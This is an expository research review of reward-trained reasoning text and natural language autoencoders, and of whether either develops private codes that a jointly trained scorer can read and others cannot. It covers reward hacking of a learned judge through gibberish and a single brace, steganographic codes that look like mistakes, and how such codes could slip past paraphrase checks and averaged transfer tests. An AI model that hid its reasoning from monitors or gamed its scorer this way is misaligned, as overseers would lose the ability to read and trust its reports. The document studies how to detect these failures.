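A scorer that passes tests before training can still fail during it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested a small model fine-tuned to judge whether answers to mathematics problems were correct. The judge did well on fixed sets of answers, but when it supplied the reward for training another model, its scores tracked GPT-4o's judgments for about 450 iterations and then diverged sharply. The model being trained had learned to produce outputs that the judge wrongly accepted as correct, such as a single character (an opening brace, for example) or a long stretch of meaningless text. Tests on ordinary answers had not revealed this weakness.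 The same tricks might not work on a likelihood scorer, because this judge gave verdicts instead of likelihoods.

The failed training runs in *NOVER* showed that likelihood rewards can be just as unstable. With all of *NOVER*'s safeguards in place, training stayed stable for more than 200,000 steps. A benchmark that scores each writer once cannot reveal either outcome.

Ranard's design may somewhat reduce the pressure on the writer's hidden working, because the scorer reads only the short forecast. A reward would shape the working only through its effect on the forecast, which would still be under full pressure.

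Ranard suggests a small reinforcement learning trial as a next step, and the existing numbers would be a useful baseline for it. If a writer trained on Qwen3-8B's score reached a lift of 0.30 and the fixed loss of about 0.03 still held, the lift under Kimi K2.6 should be roughly 0.27. A lift of only 0.20 under Kimi K2.6 would leave 0.07 unexplained, and a gap that widened steadily during training would be a strong sign that the writer was learning to tailor its text to Qwen3-8B.

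## Reasoning trained on answer likelihood and read by other models

Ranard's writers were never trained on the score. Viteri, Lamparth, Chatain and Barrett trained a writer on such a score in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (ICLR 2026), then had unrelated models score its text.

The main model used to write the reasoning is Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. It reads a question and writes a short chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning in ordinary words). It then predicts the answer from that text, without seeing the question again. This makes the process Markovian, meaning that the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the text.

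### One model in both roles

With X for the question, Z for the text and Y for the answer, the reward is

R = log p_θ(Y | Z) − log p₀(Y | Z₀).

Here p_θ is the model under training, p₀ is a frozen copy of the initial model, and Z₀ is the text p₀ writes for the same question. The comparison is therefore between the trained model's text and the frozen copy's text, whereas plain lift compares a text with no text.

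As in VeriFree, the same weights, θ, produce Z and score Y, so the gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights) has a term for each role:

∇E[R] = E[R ∇log p_θ(Z | X) + ∇log p_θ(Y | Z)].

The first term trains the writer and the second trains the scorer.

A private convention could grow out of this. Suppose the writer, by chance, begins with "First" slightly more often when the answer is even. The second term trains the scorer to give even answers a higher probability after "First". That raises the reward for beginning with "First" when the answer is even, so the first term strengthens the pattern. Some jointly trained models that describe activations have developed private codes.

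One can split the reward to see where such a convention would show up:

R = [log p_θ(Y | Z) − log p₀(Y | Z)] + [log p₀(Y | Z) − log p₀(Y | Z₀)].

The first bracket measures what the scorer has learned about reading the text, which would include any code that the pair developed during training. The second measures how much the text has improved when the untrained model reads it.

Harmless learning would also fall in the first bracket. In an earlier version of the paper, Viteri and colleagues kept the scorer frozen and trained another open model, Mistral 7B, to write out sums of fifteen numbers. Up to 90% of its texts stated the correct total, yet the scorer gave each digit a probability of only about one half, because it also assigned probability to other kinds of text after the word "Answer:". Unlike a held-out scorer, a scorer that trains along with the writer soon learns to predict a number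 there.

The method also doesn't require joint training. In three runs with the frozen scorer, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 36% to between 58% and 69%. In the ICLR version, removing the gradient term that directly trains the scorer lowered average accuracy on five tests from 66.6% to 62.0%, but raised accuracy on GSM8K from 57.1% to 62.2%. The scorer still changed in those runs because it shares the writer's weights.

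### Results without the question

The last column of the table is for a model trained in the same way whose scorer could still see the question.

| Test | Before training | Answer from text alone | Answer from text and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (science, multiple choice) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (many subjects, multiple choice) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
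| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Hiding the question lowers performance by less than four percentage points on average, though the drop is 13 points on MMLU. The trained texts evidently contain most of what the scorer needs.

Llama's reasoning improved less than its scores did, because part of what it learned was to put the useful information in the text. Before training, it scored below the roughly 25% that guessing would get on MMLU's four-option questions. In the paper's example of a sum, the untrained model gives general advice about adding numbers in groups and reaches its length limit without adding anything.

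### The KL penalty and the length cap

Steganography means hiding a message in text that looks innocent. According to the abstract of *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, two things discourage it in practice: the natural tendencies of gradient-based training and a KL penalty. The penalty has a weight of 0.1 in the training objective and grows as the writer's word choices diverge from the starting model's. In coding theory, text that is less probable under the starting model takes more information to specify, so a strange private notation would incur a larger penalty.

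The divergence penalty should work well against gibberish, but it works less well against codes made of ordinary phrases, such as the 18 stock introductions that Roger and Greenblatt taught GPT-3.5 to use for 18 election years. Suppose the starting model would have used each introduction equally often. Always choosing the one that matches the year then creates a divergence of log 18, or 2.9 nats, which becomes a penalty of 0.29 at a weight of 0.1. If the scorer would otherwise have given all 18 years equal probability, the code can raise its log-probability for the correct year by 2.9 nats, ten times the penalty.

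The actual trade-off between reward and penalty varies, because training rescales the rewards within each batch. The penalty favors a plain statement over a code only if the starting model was more likely to write the plain statement. This is probably true for school mathematics, because the starting model has seen many worked solutions.

Whether training discourages codes also depends on what the code has to do. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that models learn to pass a hidden message, or to reason in an openly illegible format, far more readily than they learn to conceal their reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

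The length cap is supposed to force the writer to keep only what matters. It does this in the paper's Wikipedia task, where Llama reads 200 tokens of an article, writes 50, and must predict the next 100 from those 50. The 50 tokens are too few to contain the whole continuation.

On the question-answering tests, the cap is between 50 and 150 tokens, and the answer is a number or a letter. Choosing one of four options takes two bits, so even 50 tokens leave ample room to convey the choice, in plain words or in code. A tight cap may even encourage codes, as a length penalty can.

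### Other models as readers

In the main cross-model test, Llama wrote reasoning for GSM8K problems, and three other models computed how probable the correct answer was given that reasoning. The three readers were Mistral, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini, and GPT-2, a much smaller model that OpenAI released in 2019. Viteri and colleagues averaged the results over three training runs and smoothed them over 40 steps. Llama's reward and all three readers' scores rose together during training.

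A second test reversed the roles, with Mistral writing the text for the Wikipedia task and Llama scoring it. Averaged over six runs, both models' scores again improved together.

Viteri and colleagues conclude that the trained text conveys its reasoning in natural language rather than in encodings specific to one model. The tests show that much of the improvement carries over to other models. Some of it could still be specific to the trained model, because two models' scores can rise together even when a constant share of one score comes from encodings the other model can't read.

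Suppose the plain content of the text is worth 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 nats to Llama at three points in training, and a private code adds 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Llama's total goes from 0.7 to 1.4 to 2.1. A held-out reader cannot use the code and gains only four fifths as much as Llama from the plain content, so its scores are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, even though 29% of Llama's final gain comes from the code.

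To find the part of a gain that is private to one scorer, one has to compare the sizes of the gains across scorers and allow for the loss that ordinary text also shows when another model reads it. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, gave one model's reasoning to several models and found that pairs of models agreed more often when one of them had written it, even though they had not rewarded any of the text for its effect on a scorer.

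Averaging can also hide a code. A code can develop in some runs but not others, as it did for Roger and Greenblatt. If one of Viteri and colleagues' three runs had developed one, the other models' average score would still have risen. A more revealing test would be to take many texts for the same question from a single run and look for those that Llama scores much higher than the other models do.

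### The argument from a weak reader

Viteri and colleagues include GPT-2 in the test because it is small and weak. They reason that it should not be able to decode sophisticated steganography, so if the text helps it, the text must be fairly plain.

The rise in GPT-2's score shows that the whole gain didn't come from a code GPT-2 can't read. But the score would also rise if the text contained both a plain message that helps GPT-2 and a code that helps only Llama.

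The reader's weakness also matters less here than it seems, because a private convention is hard to read for any model that hasn't learned it. If "First" meant that the answer was even, a much stronger model would be equally unable to tell. A weak reader does provide evidence about complexity, since whatever helped GPT-2 must have been simple enough for GPT-2 to use.

On GSM8K, GPT-2's gain probably came from the final number in the text. GPT-2 is poor at math and is unlikely to have followed many of the derivations, but even a weak language model tends to repeat a number that has just appeared in its prompt. The gain is therefore good evidence that the text contains the answer in a form that is easy to copy, but it does little to show that the reasoning before the answer makes sense.

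### Answers stated in the text

The paper prints a text that Llama wrote after training for a sum of fifteen numbers. The text keeps a running total, "1 + 47 = 48. 48 + 35 = 83", and so on to "683 + 78 = 761. The answer is 761." It then rambles until it reaches the token limit. When the trained model always picks its most probable next token, more than 99% of its texts for such sums contain the correct total.

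An answer stated plainly in the reasoning is not a hidden channel, since any reader can understand it. But it makes transfer between scorers easy, because it helps every scorer predict the answer, whatever the rest of the text is like.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, measured how much transfer depends on stated answers. They cut each reasoning trace from a stronger model into ten parts and showed increasingly long portions to weaker models, the readers. On AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, they examined cases where the stronger model was correct and a reader made to answer immediately was eventually correct too. In 94.5% of these cases, the reader first gave the correct answer at or after the point where the trace stated it. Different readers had almost identical accuracy curves on AIME, mostly because they copied the stated answer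 rather than because the reasoning transferred well.

When Cheng and colleagues let the readers continue reasoning before answering, 88% of the first correct answers came before the trace had stated the result. Viteri and colleagues' scorers resemble the readers that had to answer at once, since they assign probabilities to the answer immediately after the text. The scorers also have less information than those readers, because they aren't given the question.

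Other tasks depend less on stated answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, 64% of the first correct forced answers came before the result appeared in the trace, largely because the readers had already learned some of the material. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answers have many parts, the figure was 40%, but by the time readers got a whole puzzle right, they had been shown an average of 83% of the answer's parts.

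One way to avoid this problem is to remove the answers before testing transfer. Pal and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini delete every sentence that stated a final answer and leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged. Five models then answered 100 medical calculation problems, given either the edited or the full text. The table shows accuracy for reasoning from the three strongest writers. The smallest of the five models reading the text has 1.5 billion parameters.

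| Source of the reasoning | All readers, full text | All readers, answers removed | Smallest reader, full text | Smallest reader, answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 41% | 39% | 39% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 41% | 37% | 41% | 34% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 41% | 38% | 38% | 31% |

Without any reasoning, the average was 29% and the smallest reader scored 10%. Most of the benefit therefore remained after the stated answers were removed, so the readers must have used other parts of the text. The smallest reader depended on the answers most, losing 7 to 13 points each time. These figures are rough because they come from 100 problems, but they support the suspicion that GPT-2 was mainly copying.

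Transfer doesn't require the reasoning to be right. In the same experiments, shared reasoning raised agreement between models from 25% to 66%, and they often agreed on a wrong answer. When Pal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these problems with reinforcement learning, agreement among other models reading its text rose from 11% to 39%, while those models' accuracy stayed at about 30%. The researchers add that models may agree because they share a bias towards a particular explanation.

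#### Cutting the last step

In Llama's sum, removing both "The answer is 761" and the sentence before it, which also contains 761, creates a sharp test for a hidden channel. The text then ends at 683, and a reader relying only on its ordinary meaning can't know the last number to add, because the question is hidden. That number could be anything from 1 to 99, so the total could be anything from 684 to 782. If the jointly trained scorer still gave 761 a high probability while other models did not, the remaining text would have to encode the answer in a form that scorer can read and the others can't.

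However, such a code would barely raise the reward on GSM8K, because the answer is already close to certain when the text states the correct total. The trained model does fail on 43% of the problems, but a code can't convey an answer that the model never worked out. These are better reasons than the transfer test to expect little steganography on GSM8K.

The Wikipedia task leaves much more room for a hidden code, because the writer can't state all 100 tokens of the continuation. Llama's average log-probability for the true text was still −2.56 after training, up from −3.20. In the printed example, from an article on cell death, the trained text contains the heading "Compressed text" followed by a near copy of the opening sentences. That would help any reader who can't see the article, much as recent context did in Ranard's benchmark. A code that added details of the continuation could still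 raise the reward substantially, so a careful cross-model comparison would be most useful here.

### Damaging the text and rewording it

For a second kind of evidence, Viteri and colleagues damaged the reasoning at random and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. They deleted tokens, replaced characters or digits, or cut text from the front or back, at five levels from 20% to 100%. They then subtracted the fall for the model whose scorer could also see the question.

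On Wikipedia, the model that relied only on its text lost an extra 0.46 nats when 20% of the tokens were removed and 1.26 when all of them were removed. Replacing digits made almost no difference, since encyclopedia text contains few of them. Cutting the first fifth of the text had no extra effect, but the model lost 0.25 nats when the last fifth was cut, so the useful content was mostly towards the end.

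On the question-answering tests, damage lowered accuracy by an extra 25 percentage points on ARC-Challenge and 5 on GSM8K. But both models were about equally fragile on fifteen-number sums, because a single wrong digit can ruin a running total. Replacing 20% of the characters there made roughly half of the correct answers wrong.

These tests measure how much the scorer relies on the text. Much of the difference follows from the design, since a scorer that can still read the question can use it when the text is gone. Damaging the text can't distinguish honest reasoning from a code because, unlike paraphrasing, it destroys the meaning along with the wording.

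| Kind of text | Score after random damage | Score after a faithful rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reasoning that the scorer uses | Falls | Mostly holds |
| Surface code that the scorer uses | Falls | Falls |
| Text that the scorer ignores | Holds | Holds |

Both a jointly trained pair with an effective code and a pair that reasons openly should therefore show a large fall after deletion, so someone who took fragility as a sign of openness would wrongly rate the code as highly open.

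Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, measure separately whether a model needs its reasoning and whether that reasoning still works when reworded. For Necessity, they compare the log-probability of the model's answer with and without the reasoning. For Paraphrasability, they compare it before and after GPT-4o-mini rewords the reasoning. They expect encoded reasoning to be necessary and to stop supporting the answer when reworded. To create a known example of encoded reasoning, they trained a model on reasoning in which a fixed codebook had replaced the numbers and key terms.

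If p is the answer's probability after the original reasoning and p′ its probability after the reworded version, then

Paraphrasability = (log p′ − log p) / −(log p′ + log p).

A score near zero means that rewording made little difference to the answer's probability, and a score near −1 means that it made the answer much less likely. Necessity uses the same formula with the sign reversed and p′ replaced by the answer's probability without any reasoning. If the answer has a probability of 0.90 with the original reasoning and 0.05 without any, Necessity is 0.93. If rewording lowers the probability to 0.10, Paraphrasability is −0.91. Together, these scores suggest a surface code.

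Dividing by the sum of the logarithms makes the measure very sensitive when the answer is almost certain. A fall from 0.99 to 0.98 scores −0.34, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.30 scores only −0.27, even though the second loses 50 times as many nats. Probabilities are often near one when trained reasoning states its answer, so small, harmless effects of rewording could look serious. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing each model's scores with those from before it was trained on the problem behavior, but also reporting the loss in nats would make false alarms easier to spot.

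The same comparison would be easy to run on Llama's texts. A faithful rewrite of the sum would keep every running total and the final 761, so the answer's likelihood should fall little if the text has no hidden channel. If it fell much more under the jointly trained scorer than under Mistral or Phi on the same rewrites, that would suggest that the pair had developed a surface convention.

### Sufficient reasoning and faithful reasoning

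Viteri and colleagues' method ensures that the text is sufficient to produce the answer, but not that it describes how the model reached that answer. The model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a plausible justification that happens to be correct. The researchers think the KL penalty and the length cap make this unlikely, but they do not claim full faithfulness, and they leave studies with human readers for future work.

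How plausible this is depends on the task. Llama almost certainly can't add fifteen numbers without writing out intermediate steps, so it probably does use its running totals to reach the answer. On a multiple-choice science question, it may compute the answer before it writes the explanation. Such an explanation could pass both a paraphrase check and a transfer test, because all the information it gives about the answer is in plain words.

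## Explanations of activations checked by rewording and by a second reader

Two 2026 studies checked systems that write explanations of activations and have access to the target activation itself. Anthropic reworded explanations from its own systems. Hiskias Dingeto, a researcher at StackOne Technologies, reworded explanations from a released system and, in a separate experiment, gave explanations to a second scorer.

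### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. In an NLA, the compressed form is English text. Each NLA uses three copies of one language model.

The first copy, which stays frozen, reads a passage, and the researchers record its activation at one token, usually in a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They then insert that activation, in place of a word, into a prompt that asks the second copy, the writer, to describe it. The writer answers with four or five short snippets, up to about 500 tokens in total. The third copy, the scorer, reads only those snippets and converts them into a reconstructed activation.

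In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The writer described humorous verse that would probably end with "rabbit", and Opus then ended its line with that word. The description also quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the passage.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to guess what a model would be thinking about at the end of each passage, and fine-tuned the writer and the scorer on these guesses. They then trained the two copies together. The writer describes each activation several times, and the scorer learns to reconstruct the activations from those descriptions. Reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce the descriptions with the lowest reconstruction error, while a KL penalty keeps the writer close to its style from the first stage.

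In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Garbled text that a scorer can decode is a crude hidden channel, so the reward alone doesn't prevent hidden channels.

### Squared error as a likelihood

An NLA scores no token probabilities, but its reward is still a log-likelihood under a normal (Gaussian) distribution centered on the reconstruction. Write h for the activation, a list of d numbers, ĥ(Z) for the reconstruction from the text Z, and σ² for the variance, which is fixed and the same in every direction. The log-probability density of the true activation is

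log p(h | Z) = −‖h − ĥ(Z)‖² / (2σ²) − (d/2) log(2πσ²).

The last term is the same for every text, so it cancels in the lift. Without any text, the best constant guess is the mean activation, h̄, which gives

lift = [‖h − h̄‖² − ‖h − ĥ(Z)‖²] / (2σ²).

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the average squared distance from the mean. If the average squared distance is 0.50 and the descriptions leave an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. With σ² = 0.01, the average lift is 17.5 nats, which is 70% of the 25 nats a perfect reconstruction would reach. FVE is therefore the average lift as a share of its maximum, and unlike the number of nats, it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of σ².

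Unlike a token likelihood, squared error rewards only information that improves the scorer's single best guess, so a description that only makes the scorer more certain of the same guess gets no reward. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) explains that the released systems also ignore the overall size of an activation and compare only directions. For two vectors of length one, the squared error is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so a score based on the cosine ranks descriptions in the same order.

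In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use minus the logarithm of the error as the reward. This is also a Gaussian log-likelihood, up to scale and a constant, if one chooses the σ² for each description that makes the true activation most probable. Descriptions of a given activation keep the same ranking, but the sizes of their rewards change. Cutting the squared error from 0.20 to 0.10 raises the reward as much as cutting it from 0.80 to 0.40.

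The logarithm could make codes more attractive late in training, because small details remain valuable after the plain content already explains most of the variance. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed training but gave better-written and more coherent text at the same FVE. This result is consistent with that explanation, but it could have other causes.

### Rewording Claude's explanations

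To look for a hidden channel, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the explanations in five ways and measured the FVE again.

| Change to the explanation | What it should destroy | Effect on FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the bullet points | Codes in the order of the snippets | Small drop |
| Paraphrase | Codes in wording | Small drop |
| Translate into French | Codes in English words and spelling | Small drop |
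| Rewrite for coherence, removing contradictory claims | Wording and some content | Large drop |
| Summarize in two or three sentences | Wording and much of the content | Large drop |

They conclude that there is little evidence of steganography. The French translation is the hardest of the three meaning-preserving tests because it leaves little English wording apart from names and quotations. A scorer that had relied on particular English phrases should have done badly on it.

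For those three changes, the gap between the original and reworded text also didn't widen during training, as it would have if a surface code had been growing. The writer had not yet received the reward at the start of the second stage, so its text from then provides the unrewarded baseline that a paraphrase check needs. Training then roughly doubled the FVE, from between 0.3 and 0.4 to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the unchanged gap was a smaller share of the lift at the end than at the beginning.

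The large drops are harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected them, because the coherence rewrite and the summary both remove information, and they don't consider them clear evidence of steganography. This explains the summary's drop well, but the coherence rewrite's drop less well, because that rewrite removes claims that contradict each other. Such claims can't all be true, so the scorer may be using some false statements. Deleting the same number of claims at random would show whether the contradictory ones matter more than others. The gaps for these two rewrites may also have grown late in training, which makes that control more worthwhile.

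An average FVE could also miss a narrow code. If one direction accounts for 1% of the variance in activations, a code that described it perfectly would raise the FVE by at most 0.01. The reward for learning the code would usually be small too, but that direction could still matter a great deal to someone checking a model for hidden motives.

Nothing in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They think enough optimization would probably lead to steganography eventually, though they have not seen it happen. Their list of limitations includes text that is "only seemingly interpretable", which is the case most likely to fool a human reader. Paraphrasing explanations during training might limit a code in the wording, but it would not remove one in the claims themselves.

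### Which words carry the score

Dingeto's July 2026 paper, *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, includes a rewording test on a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The score is the cosine between the true and reconstructed activations after subtracting the mean, rescaled so that mismatched pairs average 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The share of variance explained (FVE) is about the square of this cosine, so a score of 0.84 corresponds roughly to an FVE of 0.7.

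| Change to the explanation | Score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

The explanations pass the paraphrase check comfortably. Paraphrasing lowered their score by 11%, and a code that depended on exact wording would probably have lost much more. There is no baseline from an unrewarded writer to compare this with. The loss is close to the 8% that Roger and Greenblatt found for ordinary answers, but the two scores measure different things.

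Masking the content words damages both honest text and codes, so it mainly shows that the scorer relies on the subject matter. When Dingeto gave the scorer the original passage instead of the explanation, the passage scored only 0.27. The scorer's familiarity with the style of the explanations accounts for part of the difference between the two scores, but not most of it, according to Dingeto.

### Flipping one claim at a time

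Explanations can convey the subject of a passage correctly and still be wrong about its details. To test whether the details matter, Dingeto had a language model pick out specific claims and change one at a time, leaving the rest of the explanation alone. If Z is the explanation, Z′ is the version with one claim changed, and r is the score, the reconstruction's dependence on that claim is

Δ = r(Z) − r(Z′).

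Dingeto calls a claim grounded when Δ exceeds a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

This test needs an editor that changes only the claim. The first language model Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68% of the time. Most of its invalid edits also rewrote material around the claim, and these extra changes made grounding look about seven times as common as it was. The published figures come from an editor whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

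Removing all the content words ruins the score, but changing almost any single claim has no effect, probably because the text is repetitive. In the couplet example, every snippet mentioned carrots or rabbits, so the scorer could still identify the subject as a rabbit if one mention changed. The general subject, which Dingeto calls the gist, comes from many words at once, and paraphrasing preserves nearly all of them.

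#### Why 2% is a lower bound

The flip test misses some claims that carry information. As a control, Dingeto appended topics to explanations and ranked the results by reconstruction score. This recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test had the same sensitivity, the true share of grounded claims would be about 7.5% (2.1% / 0.28). This estimate is rough because the control used topics rather than specific details, and appended them rather than flipping existing claims.

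Repetition also lowers the figure. If an explanation names a king twice and the editor changes only one mention, the score may barely move even though the scorer used the name. Many small contributions can also fall below the threshold. The threshold can't be lowered much further, because 95% of flips known to carry no signal produced changes of up to about 0.017.

A claim can be true of the passage and still contribute nothing to the score, because grounding measures what the scorer uses. The 2% figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 98% of claims are false or useless.

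Still, most of the details were probably missing from the activations. Dingeto fitted simple linear classifiers, known as probes, to read facts directly from the activations. After correction for chance, they recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the gist about 18% of the time at a single position. With activations averaged over many positions, they recovered the gist about half the time. The writer apparently added invented details to a correct general picture. Those details would mislead a reader, but a hidden code isn't needed to explain them.

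### Private codes that look like mistakes

To study codes directly, Dingeto needed texts whose facts were known exactly. Dingeto used artificial stories with five blanks: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Each blank had between 8 and 20 possible values. Dingeto trained small language models from scratch on 120,000 such stories and recorded their activations after the first three blanks but before the last two. The activity and the ending could not be determined from the text up to that point.

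A second scenario, about a marketplace, used different blanks, two sentence templates and a variable recording point. In both scenarios, Dingeto first trained the writer and scorer on correct descriptions of whole stories, then alternated between refitting the scorer and training the writer on its own best-scoring texts.

All five standard runs developed private codes, three with stories and two with the marketplace. The table shows one explanation, which scored 0.94. The last column gives the drop in score when Dingeto changed the stated word.

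| Blank | Truth | Explanation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The explanation reads like an ordinary sentence with mistakes in it, but the reconstruction depends on three of the mistakes and hardly at all on the one correct word. "Paint" is the clearest case. The activation contained no information about the activity, so the word must have given the scorer some other information.

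Such a code can develop without any plan to deceive. Suppose the writer happens to say "market" for a certain group of activations, most of which come from stories set elsewhere. Because the error is consistent, the scorer can learn what those activations have in common, and its reconstructions improve. The better score then reinforces the writer's mistake.

Much of the information was also available to the writer in the activations. In the marketplace runs, probes on the activations got some of the blanks right 55–72% of the time, but the writer stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. In the released Qwen system, by contrast, most of the details were missing from the activations.

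A paraphrase check could easily miss these codes. A faithful rewrite might turn "carrying a mirror" into "with a mirror in her hands", which keeps the code word "mirror". Replacing "market" with "bazaar" might disrupt the code, but it would also move a correct word outside the scorer's small vocabulary. Both rewrites keep the false claim, because a paraphrase is meant to preserve a text's meaning whether or not the text is true.

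### Giving the text to a second reader

Dingeto found the codes by comparing grounding with truth, then tested whether they were private by repeating the claim flips with a second scorer. This scorer read the same explanations but had been trained without seeing the text of the pair being examined.

Under the original scorer, 53% to 89% of the claims in the coded blanks were grounded, compared with 8% to 23% under the independent scorer. True claims were grounded under both scorers.

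That contrast distinguishes a private code from a weaker reader. A reader that is worse at reconstructing activations should be less sensitive to true and false claims alike, while one that lacks the code should lose sensitivity only to the coded claims. The overall score was 0.17 to 0.38 lower under the independent scorer in the standard runs, but either explanation could account for that drop.

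When claims are counted by whether their drops exceed a threshold, a uniformly weak second reader could look selective if true claims had larger drops to begin with. Suppose the second reader is only 40% as sensitive to everything. The drops for "market", "mirror" and "paint" would fall from 0.10, 0.11 and 0.14 to about 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06, so two of the three would no longer count as grounded at a threshold of 0.05. A true claim with a drop of 0.33 would still count, at 0.13. Comparing the average drops, as well as the shares above the threshold, would rule out this explanation.

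Another part of the study makes that objection less likely. Dingeto retrained the small language models with RECAP, which also trains a model to let simple linear readouts recover chosen facts from its activations. Writers trained on these models stated the chosen facts almost perfectly, and no codes appeared in five runs. The original and independent scorers differed by only about 0.003. An independent scorer can evidently do as well as the original when the text is honest, although these activations may also have been easier to describe.

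#### A reader trained on different sentences

The independent scorer might still have shared some biases with the original, because both were trained on descriptions built from the same sentence templates. Dingeto therefore trained another scorer on separate paraphrases that used different sentence frames, put the facts in a different order, and shared only the words that filled the blanks with the earlier descriptions.

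The results stayed within about 0.05 of the earlier ones across three runs with different random seeds. Grounding in the coded blanks remained low, while true claims remained grounded.

This test shows that the true claims don't depend on a particular sentence template, since a reader that learned different templates can still use them. It also makes it less likely that the first independent scorer missed the codes because of a quirk in its training sentences. Only the pair that trained together seems to share the convention. All the scorers had only the small vocabulary for the blanks in common, so the experiment didn't test a reader that had learned different words.

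A reader trained on paraphrases is a second reader that learned to associate facts with activations through other sentences, so it would be a good held-out scorer in a real system. Scoring with it is not a paraphrase check, because the explanation itself stays unchanged.

#### Second readers for released systems

The sandbox models are tiny, and their descriptions follow a rigid form. Dingeto found a similar pattern in Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters pretrained on ordinary text. With a threshold of 0.02, 48% of the words the writer stated were grounded, but only 6% were true. Those figures come from the jointly trained scorer, so they don't show whether the false wording was private.

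There is some evidence on larger released systems. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a study by Anurin in which one model's scorer could still use explanations from another model's writer. Switching scorers lost the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. For scale, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raised the FVE of an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, from 0.38 to 0.71, so losing 20% to 60% of that improvement would lower FVE by 0.07 to 0.20.

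Private conventions may not account for all of this drop in score. The two models may organize their activations differently, and the second scorer may be unfamiliar with the first writer's style. A suitable baseline would be the drop for text written before reinforcement learning and passed between the same models.

Anurin also found that the explanations relied heavily on made-up quotations from the input, yet they still transferred. A false claim can help many readers. For example, any scorer can infer from an invented quotation about a medieval king that the passage concerns medieval history.

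### The difference between no code and the truth

A paraphrase check and a second reader both test how information gets from the writer to the scorer, but neither compares the explanation with the facts. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction has the same limitation because it rewards text for identifying an activation, not for describing it truthfully.

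They imagine an explanation with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model has decided to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the scorer to find the right activation. If the second were replaced with a false account of the model's purpose, the score would change only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction. A false account would score just as well if it left the reconstruction no further from the actual activation.

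It follows that the score need not track truth, but the two could still be correlated in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim about the passage usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim on a related subject worsened it more than deleting a false claim on an unrelated subject. The differences were noisy, so the scorer was only a weak check on any single claim.

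Šekrst and Geld think this pattern reflects closeness to the passage more than truth. In their view, true claims do best on average because they are closest to the passage, and related false claims do better than unrelated ones because they are closer. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, which supports this view, because it should have fallen if the reward strongly favored truth.

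#### Starting from false explanations

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, test this more directly. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. One began with ordinary guesses by Claude about what the model was thinking. For the other, they told Claude to make every statement false.

| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
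| FVE afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counts as plausible here if another version of Claude judged it true of the passage. The two systems ended with almost the same FVE, although one made plausible claims about ten times as often as the other. As the ordinary system trained, its reconstructions improved but its claims became less plausible.

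Reinforcement learning did remove some useless falsehoods. In another run, Zhang and Turner began with explanations that all ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage. That sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because it used up part of the 150-token limit and, being the same in every explanation, couldn't help the scorer. But the reward doesn't discourage false statements that help with reconstruction.

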